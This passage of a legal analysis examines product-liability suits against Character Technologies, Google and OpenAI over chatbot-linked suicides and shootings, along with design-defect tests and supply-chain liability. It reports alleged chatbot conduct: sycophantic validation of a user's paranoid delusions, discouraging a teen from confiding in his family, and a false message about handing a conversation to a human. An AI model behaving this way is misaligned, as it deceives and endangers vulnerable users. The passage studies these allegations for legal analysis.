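Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not let Garcia amend it. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact, and all the contact here was through a screen. The conduct was also aimed at Sewell, and his mother was not present. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Conway let them raise this again after Garcia had gathered evidence on it.

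### The case against Google

Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to start Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought both founders back.

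Garcia mainly argued that Google had supplied a component of the app. Under the rule Conway applied, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially helped to build it into a product and this made the product defective. Google answered that the app contained none of its proprietary components. Conway agreed that Google would not be liable as a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But the complaint alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied designing or managing any part of the app.

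The component theory against Google depended on the model's human-like manner, the alleged defect that fits Conway's product ruling least well. She did not connect Google with the missing age checks. If a later court had decided that the mannerisms were expression, the component claim might have failed while the claim against Character Technologies continued. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, described the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. The product ruling concerns the app, so only the part of the order about Google comes close to that question.

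Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of someone else's wrong and substantial help in committing it. On knowledge, Conway pointed to allegations that Google's researchers had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Google argued that nobody can aid a strict-liability wrong, since strict liability does not require knowledge. Conway rejected this argument because a helper can know that a product is defective even if the seller can be liable without knowing.

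She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) on the question of substantial help. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack by offering the Islamic State the same service as everyone else. By contrast, according to the complaint, Google offered its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

The evidence of Google's knowledge looks weak. A researcher's general warning about language models in 2021 does not prove that Google knew an app released the following year was defective, and Goldman noted that either company might have fixed the problem in between. He also worried that the component ruling could make any developer strictly liable for anything other firms build with its model. The order is narrower, because Conway relied on an unusually close relationship between the two companies. A developer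 that only licenses a model to the home-repair company, without helping to build the chatbot, could distinguish its case from Google's, unless the model itself was defective.

### The failed appeal and the settlement

A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court normally cannot appeal until the case ends. The judge may allow an earlier appeal on a debatable question of law if the answer could significantly shorten the case. Character Technologies and Google both asked for one. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, submitted a brief supporting Google. Conway refused to consider any outside briefs, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

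She denied the request for an immediate appeal in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports two reasons: the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and the appeals court would have to examine the alleged facts as well as the law. The first reason is consistent with her product ruling, because a claim about missing age checks may not depend on whether the output is speech.

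On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The filings did not disclose the terms or include any admission of liability. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Garcia's suit ended permanently on October 15, after the necessary courts approved the settlements (Moen, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, 2026).

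Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company is trying to sell all or nearly all of its assets. Anyone with a new claim for past harm may have to share what is left with other creditors, so a claim against a supplier as rich as Google could be worth far more than one against the company that ran the app.

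### What the order is worth to later courts

A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Conway could have revised the order at any time before final judgment, and because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Lawyers can still cite the order as persuasive authority. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues against the ruling in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026).

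The product ruling could also be rejected while the speech ruling stands, or the reverse, because different courts have the last word on them. Florida law determines whether an app is a product there, so Conway was predicting what Florida's courts would decide, and the Florida Supreme Court could reject that prediction in another case. The US Supreme Court has the last word on whether output is speech, because that is a federal question.

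Judges have had few chances to follow or reject the order. Moen reviewed the dockets of chatbot harm suits as of October 25, 2026, and found no other substantive ruling. The suits against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting raise the same state-law question about products, and the judge in those suits is free to answer it differently.

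## The suits against OpenAI and how a defect in a trained model is proved

Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google before she had to prove that their chatbot was defective. The plaintiffs now suing OpenAI will have to prove a defect in ChatGPT if their product claims reach trial. They include dozens of users and bereaved families, victims of two mass shootings, and at least ten US states. MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers nationwide.

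### Who is suing

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Their claims were wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). By November there were seven more suits in California, and their plaintiffs asked the state's courts to manage all eight together. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3 in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) and added four newer suits.

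That brought the number of suits to twelve. By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on December 1, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

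*Lyons v. OpenAI*, the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, is in federal court. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family was trying to kill him. A separate suit over Adams's death is in the California group. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the state cases finished. He refused in April 2026 because the state cases might not resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

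The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders, has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, filed a *Complaint* against OpenAI and Ikner in the federal court in Tallahassee. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor sued OpenAI in August.

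The other shooting was at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported seven suits in San Francisco's federal court, which allege that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the shooter even though her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". Later suits also allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to report her. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

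Florida sued OpenAI on June 1 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). In September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until more safety measures were in place (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas has brought a similar case under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A state that sues over misleading marketing does not need to show that ChatGPT is a product, because consumer protection laws also cover services.

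### Whether ChatGPT is a product

No court appears to have decided this by early December 2026. One reason is that Judge Murphy's order coordinating the California cases also paused them until a new judge took over. The pause covered challenges to the complaints, where OpenAI would normally have raised the question first.

OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is "a software-based service". National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company uses this phrase in a proceeding officially named the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Law360 reports that in Florida, OpenAI also argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. In a suit over its own chatbot, Google made the related argument that "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported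 In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

Users of the same version of ChatGPT share one set of weights and one set of filters, even though each conversation is different, which weakens the argument about dynamic outputs. A slot machine also produces a different result each time, but it has one design, and an engineer can measure how often it pays out.

The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over design decisions. In their request for coordination, they list a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), constant prompting to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability. Under Judge Conway's approach in Garcia's case, the memory would be the easiest to treat as part of the app. Sycophancy is much harder to separate from the model's words, because the agreement is in the text it writes.

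Some plaintiffs have also weakened their position by describing ChatGPT as if it provided a professional service. Soelberg's estate accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a dead woman's parents say that the chatbot was effectively practising medicine when it planned how she should reduce her anti-seizure drug. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, but OpenAI can quote these passages to argue that ChatGPT is a service.

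An early ruling for the plaintiffs might not settle much. In a case about the Uber app, *Tentative Ruling* (McLaughlin, 2023) held that the plaintiffs only needed to allege at that stage that the app was a product. In the California social media cases, Judge Kuhl treated the same question as one of law and removed the product claims before trial. Judge Schulman could follow either approach.

### What ordinary users expect

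If ChatGPT is a product, a court must next decide whether its design is defective. The California Supreme Court set out two tests for this in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff may use either. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.

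This test suits a system whose behaviour varies, because the plaintiff can focus on what happened to one user and does not have to show how often it happens. Soelberg's estate uses the test, alleging that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and put his family in danger.

OpenAI's best answer comes from *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver badly injured her ankles when a wheel collapsed into her car in a crash. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could not use their own expectations to judge a technical question about how a wheel assembly should behave in a collision. They may do so only when they can tell from everyday experience that a design is unsafe, as with a car that explodes while stopped at a traffic light. OpenAI can argue that nobody knows from everyday experience how a language model should respond to psychosis.

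Whether jurors need expert testimony may depend on the conversation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that ChatGPT helped when he asked it to arrange posts that would go online after his death. Jurors don't need an expert to judge whether a chatbot that does this is less safe than people expect, but they probably would need one to judge whether months of agreeable replies made a man's delusions worse.

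The test is less useful for ordinary mistakes, because most users know that chatbots get facts wrong and developers keep reminding them. The home-repair company would argue that its subscriber should have expected an occasional error in advice about a ceiling light. The subscriber could reply that people expect chatbots to get dates and prices wrong, but not to leave out the one step that prevents a severe shock.

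Florida also relies on consumer expectations. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), its Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not prove a reasonable alternative design, although they may offer one as evidence. That helps the families from Florida State University if a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product. But the test is harder to apply to a bystander like Chabba, who was not using ChatGPT and had no expectations about it. A court would have to ask what ChatGPT's users expected.

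### Weighing risks against a safer design

California's other test weighs the risks of the design against its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The 1998 Restatement, which many other states follow in some form, leaves the burden on the plaintiff and requires proof of a reasonable alternative design.

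Unlike a car, a trained model has no drawings that both sides can examine, so they first have to agree on what its design is. The design includes the choices people made about the training material, the kinds of answer that human raters rewarded, the standing instructions, the memory and the filters, but nobody chose the individual weights. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, saying that developers cannot explain precisely why a model chooses certain words, and suggests that alternative-design arguments may therefore not fit these systems.

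That difficulty is real but easy to overstate. A plaintiff does not have to explain which weights produced a sentence. She has to show that some available change would have made the dangerous behaviour less common, and she can do this by experiment:

1. Obtain the version of the model that the user had, with its settings, filters and instructions.
2. Replay the conversation up to the dangerous answer, perhaps 1,000 times, and count the dangerous answers.
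3. Repeat the test with the proposed change.
4. Run both versions on ordinary conversations to find out what the change costs.

Suppose the home-repair chatbot fails to mention the circuit breaker in 30 of 1,000 runs, and adding a filter reduces this to one. The subscriber would then have evidence of an alternative design, even if no engineer could explain why the chatbot left it out. Without the filter, the chatbot would give dangerous answers to 3,000 of every 100,000 people who ask, even though the company could say it was right 97% of the time.

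The experiment is harder for conversations that lasted months, because the chatbot's memory and earlier replies affected its later ones. It also depends on evidence that the developer holds. If the developer has retired the model and deleted its copy, the plaintiff may be unable to repeat the conversation. To address this imbalance, European law will let courts presume a defect in some cases.

A plaintiff could try to avoid having to find an alternative by calling a bad answer a manufacturing defect, arguing that it broke the developer's own rule against encouraging suicide. This argument would probably fail, as it would for the missing circuit-breaker step, because every user shares the same weights.

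The Raines say OpenAI already had an alternative, because it uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that ChatGPT can refuse or end a conversation, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could reliably tell which conversations to end. A song lyric is a fixed text that a computer can match, whereas a message about death may come from a novelist, a nurse or someone in danger.

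### A worked example: the crisis detector

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month, 10,000 of them with users at risk of suicide. The plaintiff proposes a detector that catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | User at risk | User not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,990 | 108,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 99,890,010 | 99,891,010 |
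| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The developer's lawyer would start with the top row. Eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, because people at risk are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones. The detector would interrupt about 100,000 people who were writing fiction, studying medicine or grieving for a friend, and still miss 1,000 people in danger. Some users who disliked the interruptions might move to a chatbot with no safeguards.

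The plaintiff's lawyer would use the columns, which show that the detector finds nine out of ten people at risk and leaves 99.9% of other conversations alone. When a smoke alarm goes off, the cause is usually cooking, but people don't generally think this makes the alarm badly designed.

Both descriptions are accurate, and neither is enough to decide whether the alternative is reasonable. That depends mainly on what happens after a flag.

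| Response to a flag | Effect of 99,990 mistakes |
|---|---|
| The chatbot shows a crisis line and withholds dangerous details | A brief annoyance, and some refused requests from writers and students |
| A trained employee reads the conversation | A loss of privacy, and about 9,100 hours of work at five minutes for each flag, right or wrong |
| The company contacts the police | Officers visit large numbers of people who are in no danger |

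The first response requires so little of a developer that leaving it out would be hard to justify. The third would be very hard to defend if it relied on the detector alone. Joshi's proposal is closer to the third. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, her suit contends that OpenAI should have included a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

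Her lawyers could combine the responses. If employees reviewed every flag, correctly confirming 95% of the people at risk and wrongly confirming 2% of the others, they would confirm 8,550 real cases and about 2,000 mistaken ones, so about four in five confirmations would be right. The developer would have to explain why it could not afford about five full-time reviewers for a year per 100 million conversations, or about 60 if it handles that many each month.

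The parties would also argue about how rare people at risk are, and the developer has the records that could settle this. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to conversations in this example, 150,000 would involve a user at risk. The detector would then flag 135,000 of them and about 99,850 others, so most of its flags would be correct.

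OpenAI may find it hard to defend itself against the Raines by citing false alarms. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, OpenAI already had a detector, and the dispute is about why the flags did not lead to a stronger response.

### Warnings about a model that keeps changing

For a failure-to-warn claim in California, the danger must have been known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Judge Seeborg noted that the two suits over Soelberg could differ on this point, because OpenAI's knowledge of the risk of suicide may not match its knowledge of the risk of violence to others. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not warn of either danger.

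A developer cannot list every harmful answer its model might give, but it can warn about general tendencies, such as agreeing with false beliefs or encouraging dependence in long conversations. If testing after an update reveals a new tendency, the old warning may no longer be adequate.

The plaintiff must still show that a warning would have made a difference. Mathias Habib's father told reporters that the family was "not worried" about ChatGPT and that his son would not have touched it if he had known of a risk. Soelberg's claim is weaker on this point, because a warning is less likely to sway a user who is already delusional. Warnings to users also do little to protect the victims of a shooting. OpenAI argued in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

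The family of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, makes a more specific allegation. According to McGuireWoods (2025), they claim that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation over to a human, but no human was there and the chatbot continued. A jury could judge whether this apparent safety feature worked without deciding how a model should talk about suicide.

### When a suicide or a crime comes in between

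A plaintiff who proves a defect can get compensation only if the defect caused the harm. California courts ask whether the defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and it usually was not if the same harm would have happened without the defect.

This can be hard to prove with statistics, as the detector example shows. Suppose its response would save 30% of the people it catches. Across 9,000 people that is 2,700 lives, a strong argument for the design. But the chance that it would have saved one particular user is only 90% × 30%, or 27%, and a plaintiff must normally show that something is more likely than not. On statistics alone, she could meet that standard only if the response saved at least 56% of the people caught. She therefore needs evidence about the individual, such as messages showing that he hesitated, or that he had followed the chatbot's suggestions before.

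Courts must then decide whether a person's own decision relieves the defendant of liability. Under *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeals court decision, a negligent defendant is usually not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could control it. The defendant can still be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. Soelberg's alleged psychosis fits this exception better than the facts of most of the other cases do. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the plaintiff needs to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the death. That may be one reason Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide, though this will be difficult to prove because the company trained its model to discourage it.

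In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI scans messages for self-harm, so it plainly foresaw that some users would write about it. The repeated advice to seek help is a better argument, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT also discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, so the jury would have to weigh the whole conversation.

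A crime by someone else does not automatically break the chain of causation either. The defendant can still be liable if their conduct was careless because the crime was likely. A landlord who ignores a broken front door, for example, may have to compensate a tenant whom a burglar attacks. Liability depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, which differs between the two shootings.

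Ikner asked ChatGPT, among other things, when the student union was busiest. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the chatbot gave neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously suggest murder. A student could also have learned when the building was busy by walking past it, so withholding that answer might have changed nothing. Joshi's lawyers say that any thinking human would have seen an imminent plan in the conversations as a whole, and that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots", in a passage quoted by News From The States. This argument works even if the facts were freely available, because the missing safeguard is an alert and not a refusal. But Joshi would still have to prove that an alert would have reached the police in time and that they would have stopped Ikner.

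In the Tumbler Ridge cases, somebody at OpenAI allegedly recognized the danger. The plaintiffs can compare OpenAI to the therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), who had a duty to take reasonable care to protect a woman whom a patient had threatened to kill. OpenAI can reply that a therapist knows a few patients well, while it has hundreds of millions of users. That reply is weaker for an account that OpenAI's staff had already examined. The plaintiffs' claim of aiding and abetting is harder to prove, because it depends on the kind of knowledge or intent that mattered in the *Hit Man* case.

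Suits over medical advice avoid most of these problems. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His claim involves no crime or intentional self-harm, but it looks more like the mushroom guide case, in which the court refused to treat bad information as a defective product.

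### The same facts as a negligence claim

Most plaintiffs do not rely on the product label alone. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the design and warning claims in both strict liability and negligence. The table shows what each theory would require of a family that says the developer should have used the detector.

| Route | What the family must prove about the design | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
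|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The chatbot was less safe than ordinary users expect; no detector is necessary | The developer wins |
| Risks and benefits in California | The design without a detector caused the death; the developer must then justify it | The family wins |
| 1998 Restatement | The detector was a reasonable alternative, and the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it | The developer wins |
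| Negligence | A careful developer would have used the detector, given what this one knew or should have known | The developer wins |

The last three involve a similar comparison of costs and benefits. Courts often assess negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, and a detector that shows a crisis line would pass that test as easily as it passes the product test. But negligence depends on the developer's conduct at the time, so the family loses if the developer had tested carefully and had no reason to suspect the problem. Under California's product test, jurors may judge the design with hindsight.

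Negligence also covers decisions that have little to do with design. If OpenAI's system correctly flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter and managers decided not to report her, the software worked, and calling it a product would not strengthen that claim. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a plaintiff named as Jane Doe accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. Lines adds a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when someone starts to protect others and does it carelessly.

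But negligence requires a duty of care, and California may not impose one for every conversation about suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), its Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's maker should not have a greater duty than a pastor. The families can answer that the young man's parents sued the pastors for failing to prevent a danger, whereas their own suits claim that ChatGPT created one.

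Whether a court calls software a product may therefore matter less than the publicity suggests for plaintiffs who have evidence of internal warnings or ignored flags. Kaley won against Meta and YouTube in negligence after losing her product claims. The classification matters more for someone like the home-repair subscriber, who might find that the company had tested its chatbot on thousands of wiring questions and had never seen it fail to mention the circuit breaker. He would probably lose in negligence, but could still win if a court treated the chatbot as a product and the jury found its answer less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

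## Which party in the supply chain is responsible

OpenAI trained ChatGPT and sells it directly to the public, so most people suing over it have an obvious defendant. Other AI systems pass through several companies before reaching the public. Suppose the home-repair company paid a specialist firm to fine-tune the developer's model, which means training it further for a particular task. The subscriber reads the chatbot's answer about the ceiling light aloud to a houseguest, who is up the ladder doing the work. The answer doesn't mention switching off the circuit breaker, and she gets an electric shock. She could sue the developer, the specialist firm, the home-repair company or the subscriber.

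| Party | If the chatbot is a product | If it is a service | If it is information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable if its model was defective, or if it helped to build the defect into the chatbot | Liable if it was careless and owed the guest a duty of care | Probably not liable for a mistake in the content, like the publisher of the mushroom guide |
| Fine-tuning firm | Liable on the same terms for its adapter | Liable if it trained or tested the adapter carelessly | Liable, if at all, for carelessness with content it wrote or chose |
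| Repair company | Usually liable as the seller, even if it could not have found the fault | Liable if it chose, tested or supervised the chatbot carelessly | Liable, if at all, for carelessly giving advice that it expected people to act on |
| Subscriber | Liable only if careless | Liable only if careless | Liable only if careless |

The label doesn't affect the subscriber's liability, because he isn't selling anything. The guest would argue that a reasonable host would have switched off the circuit. The subscriber's carelessness would not normally excuse the companies, because they could easily foresee that people would follow the chatbot's advice. But in most states a jury could assign a share of the blame to him, and a share to the guest.

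A court might also apply different labels to different companies. A developer that runs the model on its own computers and charges the repair company for each answer looks like a service provider, even if the finished chatbot is a product. The guest would then have to prove carelessness to hold the developer liable, but not to hold the repair company liable.

### The rule for component makers

US courts worked out in machinery cases how to divide responsibility along a supply chain. One of the clearest statements is the Supreme Court of Tennessee's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al.* (2001). Davis worked at a Sharp factory in Memphis, on a line of presses made by Komatsu that stamped metal parts for microwave ovens. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything interrupted it. Another company, Orii, had designed the line's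 layout to Sharp's specifications, with a robot inside the last press's light curtain, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In September 1996 Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

Davis settled with Orii, and a federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee court whether state law had a special rule for component makers. The Tennessee court said it did, and adopted section 5 of the 1998 Restatement. Like the rule Judge Conway applied to Google, section 5 makes a supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into the design of a product and the integration makes that product defective. In both cases, the defect must cause the harm.

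California follows the same rule, according to the state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, published by Justia. The rule favoured Komatsu, because even Davis's expert witness criticised the line as a whole, not the press.

Under the official commentary, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a component specially for the finished product, helps change the product so the component will fit, or plays a large part in choosing the component. It does not do so merely by building to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice.

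The main argument for the rule is that a supplier would otherwise have to hire experts to inspect machines it had no part in designing. That makes sense for the presses, since Sharp could see that the light curtain was off. It makes less sense for a language model, because the repair company cannot inspect the weights for faults and the developer usually knows far more about how the model fails. A court applying section 5 to AI would therefore have good reason to interpret "defective in itself" broadly.

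### A model reached through an online interface

Many companies that use a model never receive its weights. Their software sends questions to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API) and receives answers. The developer will say that its model is a general-purpose raw material, safe until someone uses it unsuitably. The Supreme Court of Tennessee cited an earlier case in which a raw-material supplier had no duty to anticipate how a safe material might become dangerous in another company's medical device.

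The guest could answer by testing each part of the chatbot separately, in an experiment like the one in the previous section. The table gives two sets of invented results.

| Version tested | Warnings missing in 1,000 answers, first case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 2 |
| Model with the adapter | 28 | 3 |
| Model with the repair company's instructions | 3 | 3 |
| Model with both | 30 | 30 |

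In the first case, the adapter causes most of the failures, so the fine-tuning firm supplied a defective component. In the second, the adapter and the instructions are nearly harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, the adapter may have taught the model to copy the style of short repair manuals, and the instructions may have told it to answer in three sentences. Neither component is clearly defective alone, so the guest has to show that a supplier took part in combining them.

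The fine-tuning firm probably did, because it designed the adapter specially for this chatbot. It could still avoid liability if it only followed the repair company's specifications, for example by training on examples the company chose. The developer is less likely to be liable if it only published a manual and answered support questions. It would be more likely to be liable if its engineers had written the instructions or helped to build the application, which is close to what Garcia alleged about Google.

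Running the model through an API also gives the developer control that Komatsu lacked after delivering its presses. The developer can change the model for every customer at once, add a filter, or cut a customer off. Having this control is not the same as designing the repair company's chatbot, so it matters more for negligence. A developer that had received complaints about dangerous wiring advice, and could have corrected it for everyone, would struggle to justify not doing so. If the developer's own update introduced the fault after the repair company had tested the chatbot, the guest could also argue that the component itself had become defective.

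### Weights that someone else has altered

A developer that lets people download its model's weights gives up most of this control. Some courts strictly apply section 402A's requirement that a product reach the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design, even though it knew its customer had cut the hole.

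The developer can blame an alteration only if it caused the injury. If someone fine-tuned the weights to give better plumbing advice, but the original model already failed to mention the circuit breaker, the developer cannot blame the change. Causation is easier to test with published weights than with a hosted model, because anyone with enough computing power can run the original.

The developer has a much better defence if someone trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which resembles the moulding-machine factory cutting a hole in the safety gate. But many alterations fall between these examples, because fine-tuning on harmless material can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Unlike the factory, a firm that fine-tunes open weights is using them as the developer intended. The guest could therefore argue that safeguards that disappear in ordinary use were badly designed.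 She would need to identify better safeguards. If the only alternative is to keep the weights private, she is objecting to the whole category of open models, and courts seldom hold a whole category of product defective.

A failure-to-warn claim may be more promising. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed its guard. The same New York court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of using an altered machine, even if it is not liable for the alteration. A developer that knows fine-tuning weakens its safeguards could likewise be liable if it does not tell people who download its weights to retest them after fine-tuning.

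Whoever altered the model is the more natural defendant if the change caused the harm. A firm that sells the altered model takes on a seller's liability, and the EU's new rules treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. An anonymous hobbyist who gives the altered weights away is usually not strictly liable, and the injured person may never be able to identify them.

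### The company that puts the system to use

The deployer is usually the easiest party to find, and it has trouble blaming the software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even if they had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week, and didn't get the discount.

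In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. California has since barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense.

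The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. Rivers found that an airline owes its customers a duty of care about what it tells them. He also saw no reason Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling against Air Canada comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it has little formal authority even in Canada. Its finding of carelessness also rests on little evidence. Air Canada did not show how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal inferred a lack of reasonable care largely from the wrong answer. In *Walters*, OpenAI won partly because the court refused to infer carelessness from a wrong answer. The difference can be defended, because an airline can check a chatbot's statements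 about its own fares far more easily than a developer can check statements about everyone.

*Moffatt* also shows that classifying something as information does not always defeat a claim. The publisher of the mushroom guide had no duty to check the author's facts, but Air Canada was telling its own customer about its own business. Many US states recognise a similar claim for physical injury, under section 311 of the 1965 Restatement. That claim can protect third parties whom the speaker should expect to be endangered, so the houseguest could try bringing one against the repair company.

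The supplier of a system that makes decisions may say that only its customers decide anything. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that in February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law applies to employers, but it defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

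In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California let part of the case continue. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent because, on the facts alleged, its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it.

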